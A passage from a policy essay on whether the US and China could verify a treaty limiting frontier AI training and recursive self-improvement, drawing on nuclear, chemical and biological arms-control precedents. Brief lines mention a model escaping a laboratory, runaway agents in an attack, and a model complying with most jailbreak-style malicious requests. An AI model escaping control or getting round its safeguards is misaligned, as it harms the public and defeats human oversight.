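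Some chips are already shipped without reliable paperwork. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At about $31,000 each, the price implied by the MIRI draft, that would be up to 96,000 H100s, more than three times the number needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations. Beijing may know about these chips, and many may be in ordinary commercial data centres, but it would have to declare them to the country that banned their sale. Barnett also expects that governments might stockpile chips before a treaty took effect, or refuse to open military data centres to inspectors.

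MIRI responds to the objection that governments would cheat by arguing that large secret projects have to escape many different checks. Baker and colleagues list several that don't depend on finding the chips. Suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment have sales records, infrared images can show heat, and social media posts sometimes reveal construction work. Inspectors could also compare a declared data centre with its building plans to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

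These checks can be effective together even if each is fairly weak. If four of them each had a 30% chance of exposing a site in a given year, and their failures were unrelated, the chance of exposure would be 76% in the first year and 94% within two years. Inspectors therefore have an advantage when the secret work takes years. They have much less of an advantage against a project that needs only a few months or is small enough to fit in an ordinary office building.

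### Training across many small sites

A developer can also spread one training run across many sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes this as a gap in the institute's own draft treaty. The draft bans joining small clusters for prohibited training, but a cluster with fewer than 16 H100s looks legal by itself, so its owner could deny that it was part of a larger run.

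As a fix, MIRI proposes limiting memory as well as speed. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI's simulations, this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. Any technician could report the network, and an inspection of one site might expose links to the rest.

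MIRI concludes that such a network would very probably not stay secret, which seems right for a frontier-scale run. If each site had only a 0.1% chance of exposing the project, 10,000 sites would make exposure almost certain. However, a run of 10^24 operations needs only about 290 chips for 100 days. Those chips could be split into 18 clusters of 16, which at the same odds would have about a 2% chance of exposure. Coordinating the sites over ordinary internet connections would raise these figures, but probably not by enough to make exposure likely. As training dangerous models takes less computation, these projects will become easier to hide.

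Governments could respond by lowering the size at which owners must register, which would bring many more universities and small companies under inspection. Barnett notes that frontier companies continue to publish research on efficient distributed training. The MIRI draft would restrict that research, but papers already published would remain public.

### Models that nobody can recall

A government that deletes a dangerous model can't prove that it did. Barnett describes the verifiable deletion of model weights as an unsolved problem. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved versions, and the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte. A developer might also have taken a copy before inspectors arrived. If the developer publishes the weights, they are no longer secret, and no one has a list of who holds copies.

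Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, which matters for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A model with 500 billion weights would fit in the memory of 16 H100s. If the chips reached a tenth of their rated speed, they could generate about 1,600 tokens a second, enough for some 30 copies of the model writing 50 tokens a second each. If the model could do research, those copies could work as a small research team on a cluster that the MIRI draft does not require anyone to register.

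Thirty artificial researchers are few compared with the staff of a frontier laboratory, and they would need additional chips for their experiments. Under pacing, the declared laboratories would also keep improving their models, so a cheat with a stolen copy would soon fall behind. Under a halt, however, a stolen copy of the best model would remain the best for as long as the halt lasted.

Governments could forbid companies from publishing weights above an agreed level of capability and require better security for unpublished weights. Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state. Manufacturers could also build chips that run only approved models. The closest precedent, copy protection on digital media and software, has a poor record, and older chips would lack the feature. The only dependable approach is to avoid training the dangerous model. A treaty that comes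 too late to prevent the training would have to monitor what people do with models on a very large number of small machines.

### What researchers carry in their heads

A useful training trick may be simple enough for an employee to remember and take to a new job or a classified government programme without copying a file. A treaty cannot remove that knowledge. Restrictions on publication would slow the spread of new ideas, as American secrecy rules did for nuclear weapon designs, but they do little about researchers who already know the latest methods.

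Fairly few researchers are relevant to frontier AI. Scher gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate, within a range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. Inspectors could regularly interview the most important ones. Intelligence services could watch for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing or change jobs without explanation. Barnett thinks a government might find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

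People working on a secret project can also report it. Scher suggests rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could add asylum for the informant's family. If each member of a secret project had a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 87% for a project with 200 people and 18% for one with 20.

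Automation weakens this protection because a project that uses AI for most of its research needs fewer people. AI models are also easier to copy than researchers and harder to find. According to Scher, one advantage is that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. The objections to monitoring people are serious because a government could use a system for tracking scientists, recording their work and questioning their colleagues to suppress dissent. Scientists might reasonably fear such a system even if they did not intend to break the treaty.

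### When detection comes too late

If a secret project needs four months to produce a dangerous or decisive model, and inspectors need six months to find the project, the other government learns of the violation two months too late to prevent the result. Daley (2026) makes this point in *Proving the Negative* about a model that has already been trained and copied, writing that finding it then "provides information, not a warning".

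A warning is useful only if the time to detect a violation plus the time to respond is shorter than the breakout time. If governments would need two months to examine the evidence and act on it, inspectors would have to find the four-month project in its first two months. If they checked once a month, with a 25% chance of success each time, they would have an 82% chance of finding the project within six months but only a 44% chance of finding it within two. An inspectorate could therefore accurately report a high six-month detection rate and still warn governments too late more than half the time.

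Breakout times also get shorter as methods improve. With 10,000 hidden chips, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 290 days, so if inspectors found it after six months, there would be more than three months left to react. If the computation needed for the same capability fell tenfold in a year, the run would then take 29 days, and inspectors who took six months to find it would be five months too late. The IAEA's deadlines for detecting missing plutonium also leave little or no time to react, but the time needed to make plutonium into bomb parts doesn't shrink every year.

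Nobody can say with much confidence how long an AI breakout would take. IFP finds evidence that companies are making rapid progress towards fully automated research, but considers it less clear how much this would accelerate AI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back even millions of AI researchers. If so, a hidden project would take longer, giving inspectors more time. A hidden project would also have fewer chips than the declared laboratories, at least at first.

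Late detection can still deter cheating. A government that expects to be caught after six months will cheat only if it thinks the model is worth the punishment. This is enough to deter cheating for a modest commercial or military advantage, but not if the government believes that the first country to build a much more capable AI would be safe from punishment. Supporters of a treaty worry most about that situation.

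Daley proposes collecting evidence during training, giving inspectors a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and agreeing on graduated consequences beforehand. The consequences could range from extra inspections to suspending access to each other's markets. Continuous monitoring would shorten detection times at declared sites, but it would not help at sites inspectors don't know about. Daley warns that it would also reveal more about each country's laboratories.

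### Which version of the ban inspectors could check

These problems affect some of the five ways to word a ban on recursive self-improvement much more than others. The table ranks the wordings from easiest to hardest to check.

| Rank | Rule | What inspectors could check | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed: wait before using a new model for research | Filed weights, dates, and which models run on declared servers | Early use of a slightly different version, or of a copy elsewhere |
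| 2 | Resources: cap the compute spent on research | Total chip time and the traffic to outside customers | Small breaches, and research recorded as something else |
| 3 | Activity: no research without people | Approval records, interviews and the daily work of a declared laboratory | Approval without understanding, and research at hidden sites |
| 4 | Capability: no model able to improve itself unaided | Whether a declared model passes a test of this ability | A model that can do it but fails the test |
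| 5 | Subject: no research towards superintelligence | Publications and the code of large training runs | Small experiments and unpublished ideas |

The waiting period comes first because it concerns one model and two dates. It would be easiest to check if nobody could use the model until the wait ended. Each exemption, whether for customers or safety work, means inspectors must find out what people use the model for. Under a compute cap, inspectors must find out from the start what the computing is used for. But a company would have to exceed the cap by a wide margin to gain much, and large amounts of computing are hard to explain away. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

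Checking a ban on unattended research depends heavily on people inside the laboratory. An embedded evaluator could see whether staff steer the experiments, but a secret group with a copied model and a few dozen chips could ignore the rule. A limit on model capabilities is harder to check because a test can prove that a model can do something but not that it can't. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Under a ban on specific research subjects, the evidence of a violation may be a two-minute experiment or a conversation that nobody wrote down.

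The ranking covers only how well inspectors could check each rule. The easiest to check, a 60-day wait, has the smallest effect, delaying superintelligence by about four months in the AI Futures Project's model. A compute cap slows research more, but it restricts research less over time as each operation achieves more. Banning research by subject is meant to prevent this weakening, but it is the hardest rule for inspectors to verify.

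## Which parts of the nuclear comparison hold

The United States and the Soviet Union each expected the other to cheat, and by the 1960s each could have destroyed the other's cities within hours. They still agreed to limit their nuclear weapons, and from 1988 each let the other's inspectors count missiles at its bases. Those who draw the comparison argue that if two hostile governments could check limits on such a dangerous technology, the United States and China can do the same with AI.

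This version of the argument holds if the conditions that made nuclear agreements possible also exist for AI, even if the governments do not trust each other and a model does not resemble a bomb.

People have used the comparison to argue for different institutions. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounted, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, which would presumably inspect countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested something like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses companies to run power plants.

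Nuclear policy scholars Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace criticised the analogy in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) quotes their point that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. A government that wanted a bomb in 1950 had to build or steal one, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights gives them to every government at once. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) also argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

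The table breaks the argument from analogy into six premises.

| Premise | Nuclear weapons | AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides see a shared danger | Hiroshima showed what one bomb does | Incidents suggest what models might do, and experts disagree about the worst cases | Holds in part |
| There is a scarce ingredient to control | A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Frontier training needs advanced chips, but no fixed number of them | Holds in part |
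| The dangerous objects can be counted | Missiles sit in silos, submarines and launchers | A model is a file that anyone holding it can copy | Fails |
| Civil and military use can be told apart | Reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can go into a bomb | The same weights can serve a bank or an army | Fails |
| The state controls the programme | Governments own the weapons | Companies build the frontier models | Fails |
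| Neither side expects a decisive lead | Each superpower could retaliate after an attack | Either government may hope that the first superintelligence settles the contest | Holds in part |

### A danger both sides can see

More than 60 people from government, industry and research discussed the comparison at a roundtable in February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they considered the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons certain and comparatively well understood, but the risks of AI uncertain and still changing. In an essay for the participants, Panda suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment". Instead, models may keep improving while companies and armies adopt them, as happened with electricity and aviation.

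Governments might also fail to notice an AI breakthrough, since a new model, unlike a nuclear test, leaves nothing in the atmosphere to collect. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the air. Panda notes that analysts still disagreed about whether the particles came from a weapon, and that President Harry Truman apparently remained doubtful for years.

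Nuclear arms agreements came slowly, even after Hiroshima had proved the danger. The first treaty to limit nuclear testing came 18 years after the bombing, the first limits on long-range missiles came after 27 years, and American and Soviet inspectors first entered each other's missile bases after 43. The 1963 test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis by less than a year, so a recent fright may have mattered more than nearly two decades of knowing what the bomb could do. The attack on Hugging Face was probably too mild to prompt an agreement in the same way, although it helped put AI on the Security Council's agenda.

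In one respect, AI is a more fully shared danger than nuclear weapons. A Soviet missile mainly threatened the Soviet Union's enemies, but a model that escapes from a Californian laboratory may do its first damage in California. The US and Chinese governments therefore each have some reason to prevent such an escape even without a treaty, but much less reason to limit a model that stays under control and gives its owner a military advantage.

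### Chips and plutonium

In practice, nuclear weapons depend on two materials, uranium-235 and plutonium-239. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda argues that this fact of nature makes the weapons manageable to control, because inspectors can account for the materials even if some facts about bomb design are not secret. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. They are easier to control at the source than uranium, since only a handful of companies make them, while many countries have uranium.

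Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but no similar calculation gives the amount of computing that makes a model dangerous. Panda points out that data, training methods and model design also matter. The IAEA has used 8 kg as its significant quantity of plutonium for decades. If bombs had needed a tenth as much plutonium each year, matching Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold annual gain in training efficiency, that figure would have fallen to 8 grams in three years. Inspectors could not have measured plutonium accurately enough to notice 8 grams missing.

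A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium. A chip can train one model after another, whereas the uranium in one bomb is unavailable for the next. Capping the number of chips therefore limits how fast a country can produce models, but not how many it eventually has.

Centrifuges also leave better evidence than AI chips do. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that enrichment scatters distinctive uranium particles, which inspectors can sometimes detect long after the work has stopped. The IAEA took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium at all of them. Swabbing a room that once held AI chips would reveal nothing about what they had computed. Chip controls can still make large-scale training detectable if inspectors know where the chips are while they are running.

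### Things that inspectors can count

Nuclear inspectors sometimes counted warheads, the most dangerous objects, only indirectly. Under START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, each type of missile counted as carrying a set number of warheads. This worked fairly well because a missile with room for ten warheads could not carry a hundred the following year.

Counting chips instead of models is a similar shortcut, but it becomes less accurate as software improves. The number of running copies of a model can rise from 700 to 7,000 as soon as servers are available, while a country's missile arsenal changes little from one day to the next.

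Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. A customs officer can stop a crate, and a treaty inspector can put a numbered seal on it. An agreement limiting the number of dangerous models in each country would have no comparable way to enforce the limit, so this part of the nuclear comparison does not hold for the models themselves.

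### One model for the bank and the army

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that nuclear rules are a poor basis for AI policy because AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear technology also has civil uses, and reactor fuel is closer to weapons material than the enrichment percentages suggest. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, power reactors typically use fuel at up to 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Getting from 0.7% to 5% takes roughly three-quarters of the enrichment work needed to reach 90%.

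To turn reactor fuel into weapons material, a state has to enrich it further in centrifuges. This step is the last quarter of the enrichment work, and it gives inspectors a chance to detect the effort because they can measure the result. AI may have no such step. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for engineers to fix can, without retraining, find the same flaws for an attacker to exploit.

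Nuclear negotiators faced a version of this problem with "peaceful nuclear explosions", which engineers hoped to use for mining or digging canals, because these explosions also provide data about the bomb. The 1976 US-Soviet treaty on such explosions kept the 150-kiloton limit the two countries had set for weapons tests, and the comprehensive ban of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose.

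A limit on large training runs would follow the same approach, because it would apply equally to a hospital's model and an army's. The world lost very little when it gave up digging canals with nuclear explosives, but a training limit would do much more harm by depriving hospitals and companies of better models. The premise fails, and governments could do without it only by accepting a rule that restricts a great deal of harmless work.

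### Who runs the programme

The American government spent less than $50 billion building the first atomic bombs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' report. The same report puts current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion, and private companies are spending most of it. Companies also build leading models in China. American officials still like the nuclear comparison. Gibbons recalls that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

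Gibbons finds one useful similarity in how much depends on individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But the president answers to voters and commands the people who carry out the order, so an agreement the president signs can bind the arsenal directly. Neither Trump nor Xi can promise what a company will do unless a law, a licence or less formal pressure compels it.

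This failure is probably the easiest of the three to repair. Baker notes that IAEA safeguards already cover many privately owned nuclear companies. When governments negotiated those safeguards, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers therefore offered to open their commercial plants as well, which reportedly did much to ease the concern. Panda and LaRoche's advice to start at home supports the same approach, because a government with no authority to inspect its own laboratories cannot open them to foreign inspectors.

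### A lead that lasts

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have put dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under an international authority, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, refused the plan and tested its own weapon three years later. The agreements that people now cite as models for AI all came after the American monopoly had ended.

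Daley argues that some strategic arms control rested on parity and mutual vulnerability, and that rivals have no comparable reason for restraint in a race that might give one of them a lasting monopoly. Arms control did not require parity, since the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed the 1963 test ban. Vulnerability mattered more, because a country with 25,000 warheads gains little from its advantage if its rival can retaliate with 3,000.

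A small example shows how much depends on this expectation. Suppose that a government values the outcomes as follows:

- 4 if both countries hold back;
- 3 if it races alone;
- 1 if both race;
- 0 if only the rival races.

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Restraint is therefore better whenever p is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and inspections help because they raise each side's confidence that the other will hold back. If racing alone is instead worth 5, because the winner would dominate permanently, racing is worth 4p + 1 on average, which beats restraint for every value of p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which even certainty that the rival will hold back doesn't make restraint the better choice unless cheating brings a heavy enough penalty.

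Nobody knows which of the two situations Washington and Beijing are in, and the answer depends partly on whether superintelligence could neutralise nuclear weapons. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, interviewed Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy about their Foreign Affairs essay on whether AI will end mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. To end it, an attacker would have to disable almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once. If a country had 300 warheads that could reach its rival, and the rival's AI helped it destroy or intercept 98% of them, six would still arrive.

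Existing nuclear arsenals make a decisive military lead harder to achieve than some forecasts of superintelligence imply. They offer less protection against a rival that uses AI to dominate trade or to take over computer networks gradually, because a threat of nuclear retaliation against those actions is hard to believe. The two leaderships' expectations matter more here than the facts, since a government that wrongly expects a permanent victory will still race for it.

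### Where nuclear experience helps most

In their companion essay to the Foreign Affairs critique, Panda and McKeon call verification one of the places where the analogy still offers useful guidance. This is compatible with the critique, because negotiators can learn from nuclear history how to check a limit that both governments want, even if that history provides little evidence that they will want one. Daley makes the same distinction, describing the analogy as "methodological, not strategic".

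Panda and McKeon argue that the worse a technology's possible consequences, the harder officials find it to ignore the worst case. Fear of a surprise Soviet attack, for example, never left American planning. Governments that think about AI in the same way may demand a standard of proof that no inspection can meet. Panda and McKeon also think that politics obstructed nuclear verification more than technical limits did, and they propose an exchange between nuclear and AI experts.

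Daley is more worried about how the technical problems interact. Stronger checks expose more secrets, and rules that protect those secrets leave more doubt about compliance. Better AI tools would help inspectors find violations in a given set of records, but also infer things the host never meant to disclose. Domestic opponents of the agreement could then cite any remaining doubt to demand more checks, restarting the cycle.

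Baker, who later led the work on six layers of verification, made the most systematic attempt to learn from nuclear arms control while working as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. For each of the main objections that AI verification would probably face, Baker asked whether some nuclear verification system had overcome one at least as serious.

The nuclear precedents for protecting secrets during inspections are encouraging. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were based and let foreign inspectors stand close to missiles whose designs they kept secret. Hosts covered the warheads with soft material so inspectors could count them without seeing their exact shape. A 1998 IAEA history reported no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970, but the agency did not hold files that could help a company train a better AI model.

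The financial costs also look manageable. The organisation that monitors for nuclear tests spent a little over $100 million on verification in 2020. A single partnership, between Anthropic and Accenture, expects to invest at least $2 billion over five years in embedded evaluation, or about four times as much per year. Delays and slower chips would be a more serious problem than the money, and Baker concluded only that further research might reduce them to an acceptable level.

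The remaining objection is that governments have no laws or established practices for this kind of inspection, but every strong nuclear inspection system began as a weaker one. IAEA safeguards first covered only research reactors, then all of a country's declared facilities, and finally, in many countries, undeclared ones. The superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system whose inspectors have powers that governments can easily extend. Ease of extension matters because many countries have still not accepted the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary.

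Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each type (safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the INF and START inspections, and the test-monitoring network). That record is good but short. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the protocol, and the systems in each category faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. An inspectorate that caught only 37% of violations would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching three out of three. Baker acknowledges that the record also excludes any undiscovered cheating.

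The older safeguards did worse, missing secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Still, no country has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea withdrew first, which at least gave other governments some warning.

Baker's "qualified optimism" applies to training runs on thousands of specialised chips with built-in verification mechanisms. Such runs accounted for most of what people feared in 2023. The optimism does not extend to the small experiments and copied models that inspectors now find hardest to check, and the mechanisms Baker hoped for are still not ready. But for large training runs, the nuclear record supports the view that rivals can accept intrusive checks if someone has prepared the methods beforehand.

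### Sabotage in place of inspection

Some strategists draw on nuclear deterrence rather than arms control treaties. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, expects states to sabotage any rival that seems close to AI dominance. They could begin with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. The paper argues that because each government would expect sabotage, neither would try to achieve dominance. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. The paper says it is describing a dynamic that may soon exist, not advocating attacks.

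The idea has an advantage over a treaty because neither government needs the other's consent. It also addresses the hope of a decisive lead by making that lead harder to reach. Its critics include the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper appeared.

The penalty is much smaller, for a start. Let V be the value of winning the race, C the cost of being sabotaged and p the chance that the project survives. A government that weighs only these will continue if

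p × V > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (V + C).

If a determined government values victory at 100 and the loss of its data centre at 10, it will continue with any chance of success above 9%, so sabotage could deter it only if it almost always worked. If the loss were 1,000, as it might be in a nuclear war, the government would need a chance above 91%.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes had mixed results. Syria did not rebuild the site that Israel bombed in 2007, which the IAEA later judged to have "very likely" been a reactor. Iraq turned to a larger, more secret programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed around a thousand Iranian centrifuges in about 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them. An AI project should be easier to restart than any of these programmes if somebody has kept a copy of the weights elsewhere.

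The timing also differs. Under mutual assured destruction, a government can wait until missiles are in the air and still retaliate, so it need not act on suspicion. Under MAIM, it must attack before the rival succeeds, so it has to judge from outside how close a foreign laboratory is to success. If it waits too long, the threat is worthless, and if it acts too early, it may start a war over an ordinary product launch. The Hugging Face attack adds a complication, because a government whose data centre fails might not be able to tell foreign sabotage from another company's runaway agents.

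Sabotage and inspection can also undermine each other. A declaration of data centres is also a list of targets, so a government that fears an attack has good reason to leave some of them off. START I handled a similar fear by letting either side suspend almost all verification in a crisis while it dispersed its nuclear forces, but governments cannot disperse a hundred thousand chips in the same way. MAIM might still push the governments towards an agreement if both would prefer inspectors to saboteurs, but they would have to promise not to attack the sites they had asked each other to reveal.

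### Chemical weapons and private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better model than any nuclear treaty for rules that bind companies. It bans an entire class of weapons, and its inspectors regularly visit private factories, including American and Chinese ones. Before the pandemic they carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year.

The convention also deals practically with substances that have both civil and military uses. It bans any toxic chemical intended for a weapon, and lists specific chemicals to guide inspectors. Nerve agents such as sarin have almost no civil use and are on the most restricted list. A country may hold no more than a tonne in total of the chemicals on that list. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is also an ingredient of plastics. Factories may make unlimited amounts for civil use, but must report production above 30 tonnes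 a year and are open to inspection above 200.

AI rules could copy the structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention by pairing a broad ban on certain uses with lists of model types and computing thresholds that trigger reports or visits. The lists would need frequent revision. Novichok, the type of nerve agent used in a 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, was missing from the convention's lists, and members agreed to add it only in 2019. The broad ban already covered it, but inspectors had no routine reason to look for it.

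Chemical weapons inspectors already have the kind of pass-or-fail test that researchers want for AI. They can set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a company's other ingredients stay hidden. The method depends on an agreed library of chemical signatures. No such library exists for forbidden AI research, but inspectors could use one for declared models if each model's hash were on file.

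American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because they did not sell nerve gas, and staying outside the convention would have restricted their trade with its members. By contrast, an AI treaty might delay or forbid the models that are a frontier laboratory's main product. Even with industry's support for the convention, Congress attached conditions in 1998 that let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. The convention did not stop the Syrian government from using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, but international investigators established that it had done so.

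### Biological weapons and the missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation. After the programme came to light, Russia, the United States and Britain arranged visits to one another's sites. Russian inspectors visited the drug company Pfizer's American plants, but the process broke down before the three countries agreed on access to military laboratories.

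From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. Drug companies had worried that visitors would learn the details of their production methods, which can account for much of a new medicine's value.

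The American objection to inspecting biology laboratories, that inspectors could miss violations and would expose company secrets, also applies to AI research. A biologist can grow a dangerous culture from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines, and sterilise everything before inspectors arrive. Similarly, an AI researcher can run a forbidden experiment in minutes on chips that also serve customers, then delete the log. In both fields, an inspection intrusive enough to find the violation would expose the secrets the company values most.

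Large data centres are closer to chemical plants, because they are hard to hide and inspectors can measure what goes in and out. This suggests splitting an AI agreement into rules on large training runs, which could use similar routine industrial inspections, and rules on research, which would face the difficulties that defeated the biological weapons protocol. Washington rejected that protocol when it had no serious rival in biotechnology, whereas it would now be asking its AI companies to accept similar visits from the country they are racing against.

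## Whether each government would accept and enforce a deal

Neither Trump nor Xi has offered to let the other's inspectors into a laboratory. In both countries, some officials, executives and researchers want much stricter rules than the two leaders have discussed, while others think almost any shared rule would help the other country.

### American positions

Trump's remarks about AI changed a good deal in ten weeks. On 14 September, he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. He was also arguing at the time that regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails",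 as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). When he met Xi the same day, he called for closer cooperation on "super intelligence", according to Xinhua.

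The condition about China is the most consistent part of Trump's position. He might accept a limit that bound both countries equally, because the United States would keep its lead. Compulsory inspections of American laboratories would be harder to reconcile with his speech in Shenzhen.

Several of Trump's allies prefer to leave safety to the companies. In September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable for what they build, but he also thought it important for the US to stay ahead. In November he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. Voluntary controls need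 no new law and expose no secrets to a rival, but Washington cannot offer them to Beijing as a commitment because any company could drop them.

Anthropic wants to negotiate with China while still restricting its access to chips. Its policy paper *2028* (2026), published in May, argues that tighter export controls and measures to stop Chinese laboratories training on American models' answers could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. According to the paper, a close race would pressure companies to skip safety work and make governments hesitate to regulate, so talks with China would go best with a "large capabilities advantage". Amodei's pacing plan also keeps the chip controls.

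The paper cites some evidence for its distrust of Chinese safety practices. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason for shared tests, though Anthropic also competes with the companies it criticises.

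Other Americans would go further than pacing. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a Continuations blog post by a signatory of a public statement against superintelligence, proposes a negotiated limit on how many gigawatts of new data centres each country can build. Satellites could help check compliance, but the limit would also slow the construction of computing for hospitals and businesses, and it would not restrict how laboratories use the chips they already have.

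### Chinese positions

Official Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay were hostile. The foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. ABC News reported that Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Outside China, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had used the same phrase for an earlier essay, in which Amodei described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies.

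Chinese experts quoted by Qi argue that Americans who want to slow AI development and Americans who refuse to stop it both want to contain China and preserve American dominance. This fairly accurately describes Anthropic's May paper, which openly seeks to lengthen the American lead, but it is unfair to MIRI, whose draft treaty would give up that lead. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian gave a similar warning before the September talks.

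People in Beijing may also view nuclear history differently. Mark Beall, who met Communist Party advisers and laboratory directors there, recalls in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

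Other Chinese figures want more cooperation. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for it was growing. Several prominent Chinese scientists signed the IDAIS red lines. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, includes loss of human control among the risks developers should guard against. The framework is domestic guidance without legal force, so it is better evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously than that they would accept foreign checks.

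Chinese companies and officials also disagree about export controls on chips. According to Anthropic's paper, executives at leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of computing power is a main constraint and blame the controls for it, while officials and state media call the controls futile. Easier access to chips might therefore matter more to the companies than to the ministries that would negotiate a deal.

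The most substantial Chinese objection is that slowing AI progress in both countries would lock in the American lead. Suppose American models are three months ahead and both countries agree to halve their rate of progress. Three months of progress would then take six, so Chinese companies would reach each milestone six months after American companies instead of three. They would also lose the chance to overtake by working faster, so equal limits would require a greater sacrifice from China if its government expects to catch up.

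### How large the lead is

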